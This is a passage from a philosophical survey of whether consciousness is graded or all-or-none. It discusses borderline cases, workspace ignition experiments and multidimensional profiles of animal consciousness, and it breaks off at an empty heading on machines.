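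This leaves descriptions of experience itself, such as drifting off to sleep or listening to ever quieter sounds until you are no longer sure that you hear anything. Simon replies that these are all compatible with an exact cut-off that we don't know. He allows that we may one day develop concepts that provide what is missing. In particular, he makes an exception for Russellian monism, the view that physics describes only the structure and behaviour of matter, whose inner nature helps to explain consciousness.

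Schwitzgebel replies that the demand to imagine a borderline state defeats itself. To imagine what a state is like, we have to imagine it as definitely being like something, and a borderline state is not definitely like anything. He first developed this reply in a 2021 blog post, *On the Apparent Inconceivability of Borderline Cases of Consciousness*, where he compares the attempt to looking at a crowd through a filter that shows only people who are definitely bald. The filter would hide anyone who was borderline bald, so seeing no such people would not show that there were none.

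A reader of the post gave the example of having eye surgery under local anaesthetic. The reader remembered hearing the surgeon and the anaesthesiologist talk, without taking in what they said, and described an experience that came and went. Schwitzgebel replied that if there was definitely some experience, even a little, the reader was definitely conscious. Any borderline moments, he said, would have to be ones in which it was indeterminate whether there was any experience at all, which would make them very hard to remember.

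This reply works well against people who try to imagine the state from the inside, but Simon asks only for a description that would show a competent speaker why the case was borderline. Schwitzgebel replies that our understanding of consciousness may be incomplete. In 1500 people used the words "gold" and "alive" successfully, though they might have thought that lead shaded gradually into gold and that a sharp line separated the living from the dead. The truth turned out to be closer to the reverse. So a word can refer to a real property even if its users are badly wrong about that property's boundaries.

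The disagreement therefore depends on whether a word can have borderline cases that even a fully competent speaker couldn't recognise. If it can, Simon's argument fails, because the missing description may reflect only the limits of our concept. Otherwise, "conscious" is not vague in his sense, though he leaves open whether it is indeterminate in some more radical way. Either kind of indeterminacy would be enough for an incrementalist, who needs only that there is no determinate answer about whether the jellyfish is conscious.

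Readers' beliefs about mind and body will affect which side they find more convincing. Perkins, in *Vagueness and the Philosophy of Perception*, argues that physicalism can allow borderline consciousness but strong forms of dualism cannot. Some philosophers are so sure that borderline cases are inconceivable that they accept panpsychism to avoid them.

Another reader of Schwitzgebel's post pointed out that two men can both be definitely not bald while one is nearer to baldness than the other. It is less clear that one definitely conscious state can be nearer to unconsciousness than another. In his paper, Schwitzgebel gives two possible answers. First, a category can have borderline cases even if none of its clear cases seems nearer to the border than the others. Cars, buses and bicycles all seem equally clear cases of vehicles, yet a motor home with its wheels off is a borderline one. Second,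 conscious states may differ in how vivid or how widely available they are, and the faintest may be nearest to the border. He prefers not to rely on the second answer.

Geoffrey Hall also criticises Antony and Simon, but he argues from the logic of vagueness and its relation to knowledge. On most accounts of vagueness, nobody can know whether a borderline bald man is bald. If a snail is a borderline case of consciousness, we should therefore expect not to be able to tell whether it is conscious. We should expect the same if there were a sharp cut-off that we couldn't detect, so our inability to tell does not favour either side.

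According to *Michael Tye on Vagueness about Consciousness* (2021), Tye used to think that consciousness was vague. In his 2021 book, *Vagueness and the Evolution of Consciousness*, he presents the cases for and against this view as a paradox. If consciousness is a physical or functional state of the brain, or depends on one, it must have borderline cases, but we can't conceive of any. His solution is to distinguish ordinary consciousness from a property he calls consciousness*, which is perfectly sharp and which all matter has. A creature is conscious in the ordinary sense when its matter is arranged in the right way, roughly the way workspace theorists describe. Whether an animal has the right arrangement can be vague.

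So Tye still allows that there may be no determinate answer about some animals. Schwitzgebel objects that this requires a new fundamental property, which brings Tye close to panpsychism. He also thinks Tye is still vulnerable to Antony's and Simon's arguments, because Tye accepts that we should be able to conceive of borderline cases and yet his view includes some.

### Where the grey zone is

Schwitzgebel, who argues that consciousness has borderline cases, gives a hypothetical example. Suppose global workspace theory is true, and information in a workspace of size X is definitely conscious, while information in a workspace of size X−1000 is definitely not. If nothing changes suddenly in between, scientists could study workspaces of size X−360 and X−742 as possible borderline cases, and the idea of borderline consciousness would slowly come to seem less strange.

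On this view, the incrementalist doesn't have to say at what workspace size consciousness begins, because there is no such size. If a critic asks why a workspace of X−500 should differ from one of X−501, she can answer that the two need not differ.

But Schwitzgebel stipulates both ends of the range, and the human evidence supports only the upper one, that a healthy adult's workspace is large enough for consciousness. We learn very little from it about how small a workspace must be before consciousness is definitely absent. When participants in a masking experiment miss a picture, the picture has failed to enter a full-sized human workspace, so the result doesn't show whether a picture that enters a small workspace is consciously experienced. To find out, we would have to study creatures with small workspaces, which raises Birch's difficulty again, since they can't report their experiences.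 If one researcher thinks consciousness is definitely absent below X−1000 and another puts the limit at X−600, a fish with a workspace of X−742 is a borderline case for the first and definitely unconscious for the second. Allowing the edges of the grey zone to be vague would not resolve this disagreement, since the two limits are 400 units apart.

They also have to agree on what "size" measures, as the rat and the warehouse robot from the previous section show. The thresholds below are invented, and both rows allow for a grey zone.

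| What "size" counts | Definitely conscious | Definitely not conscious | Rat | Warehouse robot |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Every system that receives the broadcast | 30 or more | 5 or fewer | 10, borderline | 40, definitely conscious |
| Only systems for memory, planning and evaluation | 3 | 0 | 3, definitely conscious | 0, definitely not conscious |

Two workspace theorists who used different rows could agree that consciousness is vague and still disagree about the rat and the robot. Allowing more borderline cases would not resolve their disagreement, because the robot is clearly conscious by one theorist's standard and clearly not conscious by the other's. A man can have so little hair that there is no answer to whether he is bald, but everyone agrees that baldness depends on how much hair he has, whereas the theorists disagree about what consciousness depends on.

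Schwitzgebel says that where the borderline cases are depends on which theory of consciousness is correct, and he does not claim to know. If consciousness requires a sophisticated representation of oneself, he suggests, social mammals and birds might be borderline cases. If it requires the flexible learning that bees have and that sea hares, a kind of sea slug, apparently lack, the borderline cases might be land snails and slugs. A dog might therefore be a borderline case on the first theory and clearly conscious on the second. Indeterminacy may also be more common in some systems than in others. In a later post, *Disunity and Indeterminacy in Artificial Consciousness (and Maybe in Human Consciousness Too)*, he suggests that the human workspace may keep it rare, just as it is rarely unclear in basketball whether the ball has gone through the hoop.

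### Whether vagueness makes the choice harder

Accepting borderline cases can even weaken David Chalmers's fading qualia argument, which would otherwise settle one part of the specificity problem: whether a description of the mechanism should mention neurons or only what the parts do. The argument supports leaving neurons out. In Chalmers's thought experiment, surgeons replace a woman's neurons one at a time with silicon chips that do exactly the same job, so her behaviour never changes. If she is not conscious at the end, then either her experience vanished when they replaced a single neuron, or it gradually faded while she went on sincerely describing bright colours that she could barely see. Both seem very unlikely, so Chalmers concludes that she is still conscious and that the material doesn't matter.

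Someone who accepts borderline consciousness has another reply if the brain activity behind an experience works as a whole and not as a sum of independent parts. The woman's experience could then stay vivid, without fading, until, over a stretch of replacements, it became indeterminate whether she was having any experience. Nobody in the series would be both definitely conscious and badly wrong about how vivid their experience was. This reply needs both assumptions, and the second is open to dispute. But if it succeeds, neurons may still matter, and the theorist can't rely on Chalmers's argument to decide whether to include them.

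Perhaps there is no fact of the matter to settle that decision, which would be a case of kind indeterminacy. Papineau's example is an Inuit word for whale oil, which probably neither applied nor failed to apply to a petroleum substitute. For the table, kind indeterminacy would mean that nothing determines which row gives the meaning of "conscious". The rat and the robot would then both be indeterminate, although each is determinate on at least one row.

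Birch (2022) argues that it is hard to avoid a conclusion of this kind for materialists who think that only experience and science, not analysis of the concept, could reveal what consciousness is. On such a view, the concept is indeterminate between a property of neurons that is distinctive to mammals and a functional property that is much more widespread. Birds, fish, insects and octopuses would all have an indeterminate moral status. The specificity problem would be gone, as it is for rejectionists. But the grey zone would then contain most of the animals that people were asking about. (Antony disputes the step that leads here. *Papineau on the vagueness of phenomenal concepts* (2006) concludes that Papineau's argument fails.)

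Schwitzgebel instead thinks that "conscious" refers to an obvious property that our experiences share, and he hopes that this property is a single kind of thing, or close to it, with vague boundaries. If so, at most one row of the table is right, and a workspace theorist has to find out which, if any, before she can say whether the rat is in the grey zone.

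## Whether the human workspace switches on by degrees

Both measures of the workspace in that table allow it to vary in size. But workspace theorists say that in humans a content, such as a glimpsed road sign, enters the workspace all at once or not at all. If human consciousness is all-or-nothing in this way, an incrementalist needs a reason to think that an animal that partly matches the human mechanism could be partly conscious.

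### How ignition works

When a researcher flashes the word "lion" on a screen, activity can spread from the early visual areas to areas that process letters, and perhaps to areas that process meaning, without the participant seeing the word. If the word stays on the screen long enough and the participant is paying attention, the activity reaches the workspace cells, which send signals back to the visual areas. This feedback strengthens the original activity, which then produces more feedback, while other cells suppress competing contents. The loop then sustains itself, and the systems for speech, memory and planning can all use the word. A very brief or faint word may never start the loop. According to the review *Theoretical Models of Consciousness*, this happens in some simulations because too little activity reverberates.

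Feedback of this kind pushes apart signals of nearly equal strength. Suppose activity runs from 0 to 100, the threshold is 50, and each round of feedback doubles a signal's distance from the threshold. A signal that starts at 52 goes to 54, 58, 66 and 82, and then reaches the maximum. A signal that starts at 48 goes to 46, 42, 34 and 18, and then dies out. Since brain activity fluctuates, the same word might produce a starting signal of 52 on one trial and 48 on the next, and the participant would see it only on the first.

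If what people see depends on the state the loop settles into, as the theory holds, participants who rate the visibility of a word should mostly choose ratings near the top or bottom of the scale. Without amplification, the ratings should follow the strength of the signal, so a fairly weak word should get a middling rating.

### The attentional blink

Sergent and Dehaene tested this prediction in *Is Consciousness a Gradual Phenomenon?* (2004) using the attentional blink, in which people looking for two targets in a rapid stream of items often miss the second if it comes a fraction of a second after the first. Participants rated how visible the second target, a word, had been on a scale with 21 positions. They could have reported many degrees of visibility, but they used the scale in an all-or-none way. They either identified a word in the blink as well as they identified words outside it,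 or did not detect it at all.

Brain recordings from a 2005 version of the experiment fit this result. In lecture slides, Dehaene (2026) compares trials on which participants saw the word with trials on which they missed it. The early waves from the visual cortex, at about 96 and 180 milliseconds, are identical in both. The recordings diverge suddenly at around 270 milliseconds, and the difference becomes all-or-none in two late waves, at about 436 and 576 milliseconds.

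These late waves might reflect preparing a report. *Bifurcation in brain dynamics reveals a signature of conscious processing* addresses this possibility by comparing people who reported on sounds with people who only listened. The experimenters played sounds close to the threshold of hearing and measured how much the brain's response varied from trial to trial. Responses should vary most at the threshold if a barely audible sound produces a strong response on some trials and a weak one on others, but not if it always produces a medium response. The experimenters found a single burst of variation, with and without reports, that began about 250 to 300 milliseconds after the sound and lasted until about 600 to 700 milliseconds. When participants reported, strong responses went with hearing the sound and weak ones with missing it. This is better evidence for a switch than the word ratings are,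 because it doesn't depend on how people use a scale.

### The four-point scale

Ramsøy and Overgaard created the Perceptual Awareness Scale by asking participants to design their own categories. They looked at simple geometric figures and described how clearly they saw features such as shape and colour. Nearly all of them settled on four categories: no experience at all, a brief glimpse, an almost clear image and a clear image. A brief glimpse meant a vague sense that something had appeared, without any shape or colour.

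Overgaard and colleagues (2006), in *Is conscious perception gradual or dichotomous?*, responded to Sergent and Dehaene by comparing methods of report. Ratings on a four-point scale spread across the middle categories, and visibility rose steadily with longer exposure to the stimulus. Participants tended to identify the stimulus no better than chance when they chose the lowest category, and did better when they chose higher ones. Sandberg, Timmermans and colleagues (2010), in *Measuring consciousness*, found that the four-point scale tracked performance much more closely than participants' confidence in their answers or their bets on them.

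The choice of scale explains some of the conflict. Windey and Cleeremans (2015), in *Consciousness as a graded and an all-or-none phenomenon*, report that ratings on a 21-point scale shift towards its two ends, whatever the underlying experience. But this bias did not seem strong enough to split a single broad spread of ratings into two separate groups, so it probably can't explain all of Sergent and Dehaene's result.

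The results also depend on what participants look at. *Modelling visibility judgments using models of decision confidence* lists some experiments that found ratings in the middle of the scale and others that did not.

| What participants looked at | What made it hard to see | Ratings in the middle of the scale |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Words | Attentional blink | Mostly absent in 2004, present in a follow-up |
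| Numbers | Masking | Mostly absent |
| Words | Masking | Present |
| Single characters | Attentional blink | Present |
| Geometric shapes | Masking | Present |
| Moving dots | Random movement among the dots | Present |
| Striped patches | Low contrast | Present |

The follow-up is by Nieuwenhuis and de Kleijn (2010), in *Consciousness of targets during the attentional blink*. Their failure to reproduce the gap in the middle makes the best-known result for all-or-none reports less secure. The masked words in the table come from Sergent and Dehaene's own paper, so even their evidence was for a sharp division in the blink and not in every kind of difficult viewing. (Perhaps a mask weakens the signal itself, while the blink leaves the signal intact and deprives it of attention.)

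### Colours and words

Windey and Cleeremans think both patterns are real. They propose that people experience simple features such as colour in a graded way and meaningful things such as words in an all-or-none way. Their example is the word "BOW" in red letters. Someone who takes in 5% of the dots that make up the letters already experiences red, and taking in more dots gives her more of the same red. But she doesn't see the word until she has taken in enough of all three letters.

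Researchers tested the idea by giving people different tasks with the same stimuli. In one experiment, participants saw coloured words, judged either the colour or whether the word named an animal or an object, and rated how clearly they saw it. They used the middle ratings in both tasks. On the colour task, accuracy rose gradually from the lowest rating to the highest. On the word task, it was at chance for the lowest rating and about 90% for both the middle and the highest. Participants had apparently seen the words they gave middle ratings as well as the words they rated clear, so accuracy on this task suggested only two states, although the ratings suggested more.

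Accuracy on the word task could jump even if the participant's experience of the letters grew smoothly. Seeing half a word may not help someone decide whether it names an animal, whereas a faint impression of red is enough to answer "red".

An older proposal, the partial awareness hypothesis of Kouider and colleagues, allows features, letters and whole words to enter consciousness separately, each all at once. Someone might see two letters of a four-letter word without seeing the whole word. Many such small steps together would look like a smooth rise, so a person could truthfully report a brief glimpse even though no content was partly in the workspace.

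### What the ratings measure

Michel, in *The Mismeasure of Consciousness*, doubts that the four-point scale measures degrees of consciousness. Researchers who use it assume that ratings of clarity vary with how conscious participants are of the stimulus, but the ratings might instead vary with how intense and precise the stimulus looks to them. Michel thinks the usual interpretation confuses a property of what we experience with a property of the experience itself. Someone may be fully aware of a blurry shape, just as a perfectly sharp photograph can show a foggy street.

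A rating of "brief glimpse" could therefore mean that the participant was dimly aware of something or fully aware of something dim. *Unconscious categorization of sub-millisecond complex images* concludes that current methods cannot distinguish these possibilities.

The ambiguity affects which brain activity researchers take to be the mark of consciousness. Andersen and colleagues found that early activity at the back of the brain, including a wave at about 200 milliseconds, predicted people's ratings, while later prefrontal activity did not, and concluded that the early activity was the more likely correlate of consciousness. Michel points out that the visual system might produce the early wave while building a clear or unclear content that becomes conscious only later. *Weak experiences sufficient for creating illusory figures* also describes a graded early wave and an all-or-none later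 one, but suggests that the graded wave may be the better marker, and leans towards graded consciousness.

The two sides therefore agree about much of the sequence of brain events but disagree about which event is the experience. More ratings won't decide between them if both predict the same ratings.

Michel's objection assumes that how conscious we are of something can vary separately from how clearly it appears to us. *No validity without a theory* (2021) replies that the objection holds only under theoretical assumptions that the scale's supporters probably don't share. Someone who thinks that being more conscious of a shape just means that it appears more clearly would accept that a rating of clarity also measures how conscious we are of the shape. The scale is still used, and Boly (2026), in *Human consciousness and cognition go hand in hand*, describes it as capturing graded changes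 in experience.

### The 2025 adversarial test

The experiments so far compare stimuli that people saw with stimuli that they missed. A larger experiment tested whether ignition occurs when the content of experience changes. Ferrante, Gorska-Klimowska and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial testing of global neuronal workspace and integrated information theories of consciousness*, brought supporters of the two theories together with neutral researchers. The supporters agreed in advance what each theory predicted and which results would count as failures. The team then recorded brain activity in 256 people as they looked at easily visible faces, objects, letters and letter-like shapes for 0.5, 1 or 1.5 seconds.

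Workspace theorists predicted that the prefrontal cortex would ignite soon after an image appeared, go quiet while it stayed on the screen, and ignite again when it vanished and the participant began to see a blank screen. The most direct evidence came from epilepsy patients with electrodes inside their skulls. Of 655 electrodes in prefrontal areas, 123 picked up a response when an image appeared, but none picked up the predicted pair. A search with looser criteria found one electrode with a pair, but its responses came earlier than the theory predicted. The analysis could detect such pairs, since it found them at ten electrodes in visual areas.

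The prefrontal recordings also contained less information than the theory led researchers to expect. From them, the researchers could tell faces from objects for about 0.2 to 0.4 seconds after onset, but they found no trace of which face or object a participant was looking at, and little or none of the direction it faced. Participants could plainly see these things. Ferrante and colleagues therefore ask whether the prefrontal cortex broadcasts everything we experience or only part of it, such as abstract categories. (Integrated information theory also failed a central test, because the researchers did not find the lasting synchrony it predicted in the back of the brain.)

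Defenders of workspace theory replied in *GNW theoretical framework and the ‘Adversarial testing of global neuronal workspace*. They stress that ignition followed the appearance of an image in the predicted period, even when the image was irrelevant to the participant's task. They also point out that an experiment with only clearly visible images could not test the contrast between conscious and unconscious processing. This is correct, and because no image was near the threshold, the experiment also provides hardly any evidence about whether ignition is all-or-none.

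The missing response at the end is harder to explain. Participants may not have consciously noticed that the image had gone. *Protocol for testing global neuronal workspace and integrated information theories of consciousness*, a plan for a similar test in monkeys and mice, says that the theory makes no strong prediction about this moment because an animal may not notice it. But in the human experiment, the theory's supporters had committed to predicting a second ignition. If participants did see the blank screen replace the image, either human experience can change without prefrontal ignition or the ignition was of a kind the recordings missed.

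### Whether other systems need a threshold

Even if ignition accompanied every human experience, other animals might be conscious without it. Suppose a fish had a workspace with no amplifying loop, so that the stronger a signal was, the more strongly it reached the fish's systems for memory and planning. We can't learn from experiments on humans whether this fish would be conscious, because human brains ignite. Trials in which participants miss a word don't help, since a missed word isn't broadcast at all. Ignition may be essential to consciousness, or it may only be how human brains share information widely and stably.

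A theorist who does require ignition still has to define it. It could be a surge of activity in cells with long-range connections in the prefrontal and parietal cortex, which would exclude any animal without those areas, or it could be any self-sustaining surge that wins out over competing activity and spreads through the system. *Bayesian theories of consciousness* describes a still more abstract version, in which ignition occurs when enough evidence has accumulated for a hypothesis about the world. That condition alone is easy to meet, since a burglar alarm that sounds only when three sensors agree comes close to it.

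Ferrante and colleagues similarly distinguish the computational core of workspace theory, the global workspace itself, from its proposed implementation in the prefrontal cortex and associated areas. They note that theorists can respond to awkward results by changing the implementation and keeping the core. If a workspace theorist dropped the prefrontal requirement because of the missing second ignition, a bird or a robot could also qualify as conscious more easily, though the experiment tested neither.

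An incrementalist can accept that ignition is all-or-none and still grade systems by how widely their workspaces broadcast information. For example, a monkey's workspace and a human's might both ignite, with the human's reaching more systems within the brain.

The incrementalist has to decide how to score ignition. Suppose the fish lacks ignition but has three of the five consumer systems on her original list. It scores three out of five if she leaves ignition out, and three out of six if she adds it as a sixth item. If she holds that nothing without ignition has a workspace, the fish scores zero, and by Lee's test it is not conscious.

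## Choosing the dimensions

Whatever the incrementalist decides about ignition, her score puts the whole fish on a single scale. Birch, Schnell and Clayton (2020), in *Dimensions of Animal Consciousness*, use five scales and do not add them up. A species' positions on the five make up its consciousness profile. The profile describes what the species' experience is like, assuming it has any, so an incrementalist who switches to profiles is no longer asking how conscious the fish is. She also has to decide which dimensions to use, and this could turn out to be the same problem as choosing a level of specificity.

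### The five dimensions

Perceptual richness is the level of detail in which an animal consciously perceives its surroundings. An animal has a separate level for each sense and no overall one. Elephants probably have much richer experiences of smell than humans do, but less detailed visual experiences. Within vision, Birch and colleagues distinguish bandwidth (how much the animal experiences at any one time), acuity (how many small differences it can notice) and categorisation power (its ability to sort what it sees into high-level categories). A bird that took in the whole sky at a glance but couldn't tell a hawk from a pigeon would have high bandwidth and low categorisation power.

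Evaluative richness concerns experiences that feel good or bad, such as comfort, pleasure, fear and pain. Its bandwidth is the number of things an animal takes into account at once when it decides based on feeling, and its acuity is how sensitive the decision is to small differences in them. A fox with high evaluative bandwidth might weigh its hunger, the cold and the smell of a dog at once. If it also had high acuity, a slightly stronger smell of dog could change its decision.

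Unity is the extent to which an animal's experiences at one moment belong to a single perspective. Human experience is normally highly unified, but split-brain patients, in whom surgeons have cut the main connection between the two halves of the brain, may be an exception. These patients may describe in words only what appears on their right, but use the left hand to draw what appears on their left. Philosophers dispute whether such a patient has one stream of experience or two. Birds lack an equivalent of this connection, and an octopus's arms have some independence from its brain. Birch and colleagues ask whether an octopus could have two perspectives, or even nine, and think that the evidence so far leaves this open.

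Temporality is the integration of experience across time. Over short periods, we see leaves moving in the wind without inferring the movement from a series of still images. Over longer periods, we recall past events and imagine future ones. An animal with low temporality might have a series of unconnected experiences.

Selfhood, the conscious awareness of oneself as distinct from the outside world, comes in grades. At the lowest grade, an animal registers some experiences as coming from its own body and others as coming from its surroundings. Any complex animal that moves around needs something like this, or it would mistake the effects of its own movements for changes in the world. A more demanding grade is awareness of one's body as an object that persists, which an animal plausibly needs to recognise itself in a mirror. The most demanding is awareness of oneself as the subject of a stream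 of experiences, distinct from other subjects. Humans have it, and there is very little evidence that other animals do.

### Why there is no total

Birch and colleagues think the question "Is a human more conscious than an octopus?" barely makes sense. Bayne, Hohwy and Owen had objected to ranking patients on a single scale of consciousness. Birch and colleagues extend that objection to animals, and they expect species to differ in even more respects than patients do.

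They still compare species on one dimension at a time. For example, they suggest, based on anatomy, that mammals' experience may be more unified than birds', and birds' more unified than that of cephalopods such as octopuses and cuttlefish. They also say that a species has richer visual experience overall than another if it does better on all three components of vision. By the same reasoning, a species ahead on all five dimensions would have a richer form of consciousness overall. The argument against a single scale therefore applies only to pairs in which each species is ahead on at least one dimension. Lee makes the same point about athleticism.

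Lee would also say that all five dimensions concern the way a being feels, and that subjectivity itself might come in degrees. Birch and colleagues' profile does not rule this out, because they do not try to measure subjectivity.

### What makes a good set

Birch and colleagues set out three challenges for anyone proposing a set of dimensions. The dimensions must divide experience neither too coarsely nor too finely, be conceptually distinct, and allow informative comparisons between species.

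Conceptually distinct dimensions can still be correlated. Temporality and selfhood might rise together, perhaps because an animal needs rich connections between past and present to evolve a high grade of selfhood. Birch and colleagues would count that as an interesting discovery. The two dimensions are still distinct if we can conceive of one without the other, as in an animal with a smooth stream of experience but no awareness of itself as its subject. If they were not distinct, a profile would count the same thing twice.

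There are still few informative comparisons between species. Birch and colleagues would like a standard set of tests for ranking species on every dimension, but they describe their own profiles of elephants, cephalopods and corvids (the crow family) as conjectures.

On how finely to divide the dimensions, they write, "We have to be pragmatic." No set would have enough dimensions to capture every interesting difference, so they offer the five as headings under which researchers can look for finer ones. They give one empirical guide for when to split a dimension. If species with high visual bandwidth usually have high acuity as well, giving each species a single position for vision loses little information. If many species have one without the other, researchers may do better to compare them on each separately.

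This guide makes the choice of grain less arbitrary, but its advice depends on which species researchers include. Bandwidth and acuity might vary together across mammals but not in insects. Researchers who studied only mammals would then use one dimension for vision, and would discover it was too coarse only after comparing a mouse with a bee.

### Ten dimensions

Dung and Newen (2023), in *Profiles of animal consciousness*, double the number of dimensions.

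| What the dimensions concern | Dung and Newen's ten | Where they fit in the original five |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The outside world | Perceptual richness, evaluative richness, evaluative intensity, unity of the experienced world | Perceptual richness, evaluative richness, unity and temporality; intensity is new |
| The animal itself | Unity of the self, experience of agency, experience of ownership | Mostly selfhood, with some temporality |
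| Ways of processing information | Reasoning, learning, abstraction | None |

Evaluative intensity is how good or bad an experience feels. It can vary separately from richness, since a toothache may be very simple and still be agony. Dung and Newen think intensity matters especially for ethics, because the strongest reasons against hurting an animal come from how much it hurts. But nobody can yet compare species on this dimension in detail, so Dung and Newen give every species a zero on it. The experience of agency is the feeling of doing something rather than having it happen, and the experience of ownership is the feeling that a paw or wing is one's own.

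The three processing dimensions are harder to justify as parts of a profile. Dung and Newen include them because complex reasoning, learning and abstraction typically depend on conscious experience, but they add that an animal need not experience the processing itself. Two animals could then have the same experiences but differ in how well they reason. Reasoning may well be evidence that an animal is conscious, but a difference in reasoning probably does not always mean a difference in what the animal's experience is like.

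Dung and Newen's main complaint about the original five dimensions is that Birch and colleagues conflate the distribution question and the quality question. Some abilities bear on only one of these. An animal's ability to learn that a puff of air follows a tone after a pause is some evidence that it is conscious, but little evidence of what its experience is like. The ability to tell apart two nearly identical shades of green is poor evidence of consciousness, but if the animal is conscious, it suggests that the animal sees colours in fine detail.

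They therefore use their dimensions twice. For the quality question, they score a species from 0 (absent) to 3 (strong) on each one. For the distribution question, they divide the dimensions into those with strong indicators of consciousness (evaluative intensity, both kinds of unity, agency and ownership) and those with weak ones (the two kinds of richness and the three kinds of processing). Clear evidence on one dimension in the first group counts as strong evidence that the animal is conscious, while many well-developed weak indicators together count only as intermediate evidence. Low scores never count as strong evidence that an animal is not conscious, partly because a species gets a zero when nobody has studied the relevant ability.

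Even the number ten depends on how one counts. When Dung and Newen mark primates and rodents, they mark unity at a time and unity across time separately, for both the world and the self, so each profile contains twelve marks. The marks also mean different things in different comparisons. When they compare human infants with adults, they reserve the top mark for abilities stronger than any other animal's, so a 3 for a child does not mean the same as a 3 for a monkey.

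### How the dimensions change a comparison

How elephants compare with humans depends heavily on the choice of dimensions. The marks below are invented, but they follow Birch and colleagues' view that elephants have richer experiences of smell than humans do and less detailed visual experiences.

| Dimensions | Elephant | Human | Who is ahead |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| One mark for perception, set by the best sense | 3 | 3 | Neither |
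| Vision | 1 | 3 | Human |
| Vision and smell | 1 for vision, 3 for smell | 3 for vision, 1 for smell | Human on vision, elephant on smell |

In their illustration, Birch and colleagues give the elephant positions for vision and touch but not for smell. They chose these senses to illustrate the method, and anyone could add smell, but a reader who had only the illustration would miss the sense in which elephants probably surpass humans most.

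The choice of dimensions also affects whether one species ranks above another overall. Dung and Newen find no dimension on which rodents score higher than primates, so the rodent profile fits entirely inside the primate one. They conclude that, if this result survives further research, there is a meaningful sense in which primates have a "higher level" of consciousness. But they say that dogs would probably score above humans on smell if researchers divided perceptual richness by sense. The same division might put rats above monkeys on smell, in which case the rodent profile would no longer fit inside the primate one and primates would no longer be at a higher level in that sense.

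If one species scores at least as high as another on every dimension, it will still do so after some dimensions are merged, provided that a merged score never goes down when one of its parts goes up. Splitting a dimension can overturn a ranking, because a species with the higher merged score can score lower on one of the parts. This is a reason to distrust a claim that one species has a higher level of consciousness than another until somebody has tried dividing the dimensions further.

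### Evaluation as the original core

The choice of dimensions would be less arbitrary if one of them were the original form of consciousness and the others were later additions. The philosopher Walter Veit argues that this is the case in his book *A Philosophy for the Science of Animal Consciousness*. He considers perception, evaluation, unity, temporality and selfhood as candidates for the earliest kind of experience, and rules out all but evaluation.

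He thinks temporality came late because the first experiences could have been brief flashes, with no stream to connect them. He also considers unity dispensable, since fish and reptiles exchange less information between the halves of their brains than we do and still seem to have experiences. An animal that could feel only good or bad would have too few experiences for their organisation to matter much. As for selfhood, even bacteria keep track of what is inside and outside them, so this ability does not require feeling.

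That leaves perception and evaluation. Veit thinks philosophers have relied too heavily on human vision as their model of consciousness. A creature that felt only good or bad could already use its feelings, by continuing whatever felt good and changing course when it felt bad. Detailed perception could then evolve to make these evaluations more precise.

Kittel (2024), in *We don't need a Science of Animal Consciousness*, replies that the eliminations rest largely on intuition. One could just as well say that nothing can be good or bad for an animal without a point of view, which would make a basic kind of self come first. Veit also cites surveys in which people without training in philosophy readily said that a simple robot could detect colours but were reluctant to say that it could feel pain. He infers that they connect consciousness with evaluation. Kittel points out that they may instead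 think perceiving is simpler than feeling, in which case perception would be more basic. She sees the contest between the dimensions as a stalemate, though she finds the positive case for evaluation strong, because an organism has to judge what is good or bad for it before it can act to its own advantage.

If Veit is right, the scale of consciousness starts with evaluation. A being that evaluated nothing would feel nothing, however many colours it could tell apart, and the other four dimensions would describe only additions to that core capacity. We would then need to know what counts as evaluation. A bacterium that swims towards sugar responds to something good for it, and a robot vacuum cleaner returns to its charger when its battery runs low. If responses like these are enough, very simple things are conscious. If evaluation requires weighing several needs against each other, the bacterium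 may not qualify. If it requires felt pleasure and pain, we have to know whether a being is conscious before we can say it evaluates anything.

In *The Explanandum*, a chapter of the same book, Veit notes that other dimensions, such as selfhood, may also need further divisions. He also warns against treating every difference from humans as a defect. For example, a European mole that cannot see our range of colours is not colour-blind in the way a person might be, because limited vision is normal for moles.

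### Profiles that change and divide

Birch and colleagues' profiles describe species, but members of a species can differ a great deal at different ages. Hansen (2024), in *Modelling developments in consciousness within a multidimensional framework*, proposes temporal profiles, which are series of profiles ordered by age. He illustrates the idea with invented profiles of a butterfly, without claiming that butterflies are conscious. A caterpillar's simple eyes detect little more than light and dark, whereas the adult's compound eyes distinguish colours, shapes and movement. A profile of the adult alone would leave out the caterpillar stage, in which some species spend most of their lives.

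Hansen suggests comparing species by how much their profiles change, how quickly, and which dimensions rise and fall together. The last comparison could also help us decide how finely to divide the dimensions. If unity and temporality always rose and fell together in humans, we might treat them as one dimension, but a single species in which they varied independently would be a reason to keep them separate.

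Unity causes a further difficulty, because researchers need to know how unified an octopus is before they can decide how many profiles to draw. If each of its arms had its own experiences, Hansen would draw a profile for each arm and another for the rest of the animal. He also imagines an octopus whose arms are conscious separately while it rests and merge into one subject when a predator appears. Its experience of touch might then be much richer when the arms work together. Temporality can also affect the number of profiles. If an animal's experiences were hardly connected over time, one conscious subject might keep replacing another, and Hansen would then draw a series of unconnected profiles. He raises no such problem for perceptual richness, evaluative richness or selfhood, so the five dimensions are less similar in kind than a diagram with five axes suggests.

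Hansen lists proposals with four, five, eight and ten dimensions, but leaves the choice of dimensions to future research. Some of the proposals describe human states such as coma and dreaming. The same patient or animal could look quite different under each proposal.

### The same method applied to empathy

Newen, Griem and colleagues (2026), in *Animal empathy reconsidered*, apply the method to empathy, which is easier to study than consciousness. They start with a clear human case. Tom knows that his elderly neighbour is sad because she can no longer cook complicated meals, so he makes her favourite dish for her birthday. From such cases they derive five dimensions that researchers can test in animals. Three concern how well an animal registers another's feelings, situation, and thoughts or wishes. The other two are how flexibly the animal behaves and how well it coordinates with others.

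Newen and colleagues say they made pragmatic choices about the number of dimensions, the features under each one and how finely to score them. Their aim was to make comparisons between many species as informative as possible. They also apply something like Birch and colleagues' requirement that dimensions be distinct. Many researchers think that empathy involves distinguishing oneself from others, but Newen and colleagues do not make this distinction a separate dimension, because it already plays a part in four of their five.

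Newen and colleagues judge whether a species has empathy by how closely its profile resembles the clear human cases. In one experiment they discuss, a hungry rat freed a trapped companion before eating chocolate that was within easy reach, then shared the chocolate. Other researchers suspect that rats do this only because they want company. Newen and colleagues conclude that rats seem to have a variant of empathy that falls short of the full human kind.

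This answer is satisfying for empathy, since few people expect an exact point at which concern for a companion becomes empathy. The corresponding answer for consciousness is that the rat has a variant of consciousness that falls short of the human kind. If this means that the rat has simpler experiences than we do, the rat is conscious. If it means only that the rat resembles conscious beings in some respects, we still don't know whether it feels anything.

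### Dimensions for machines

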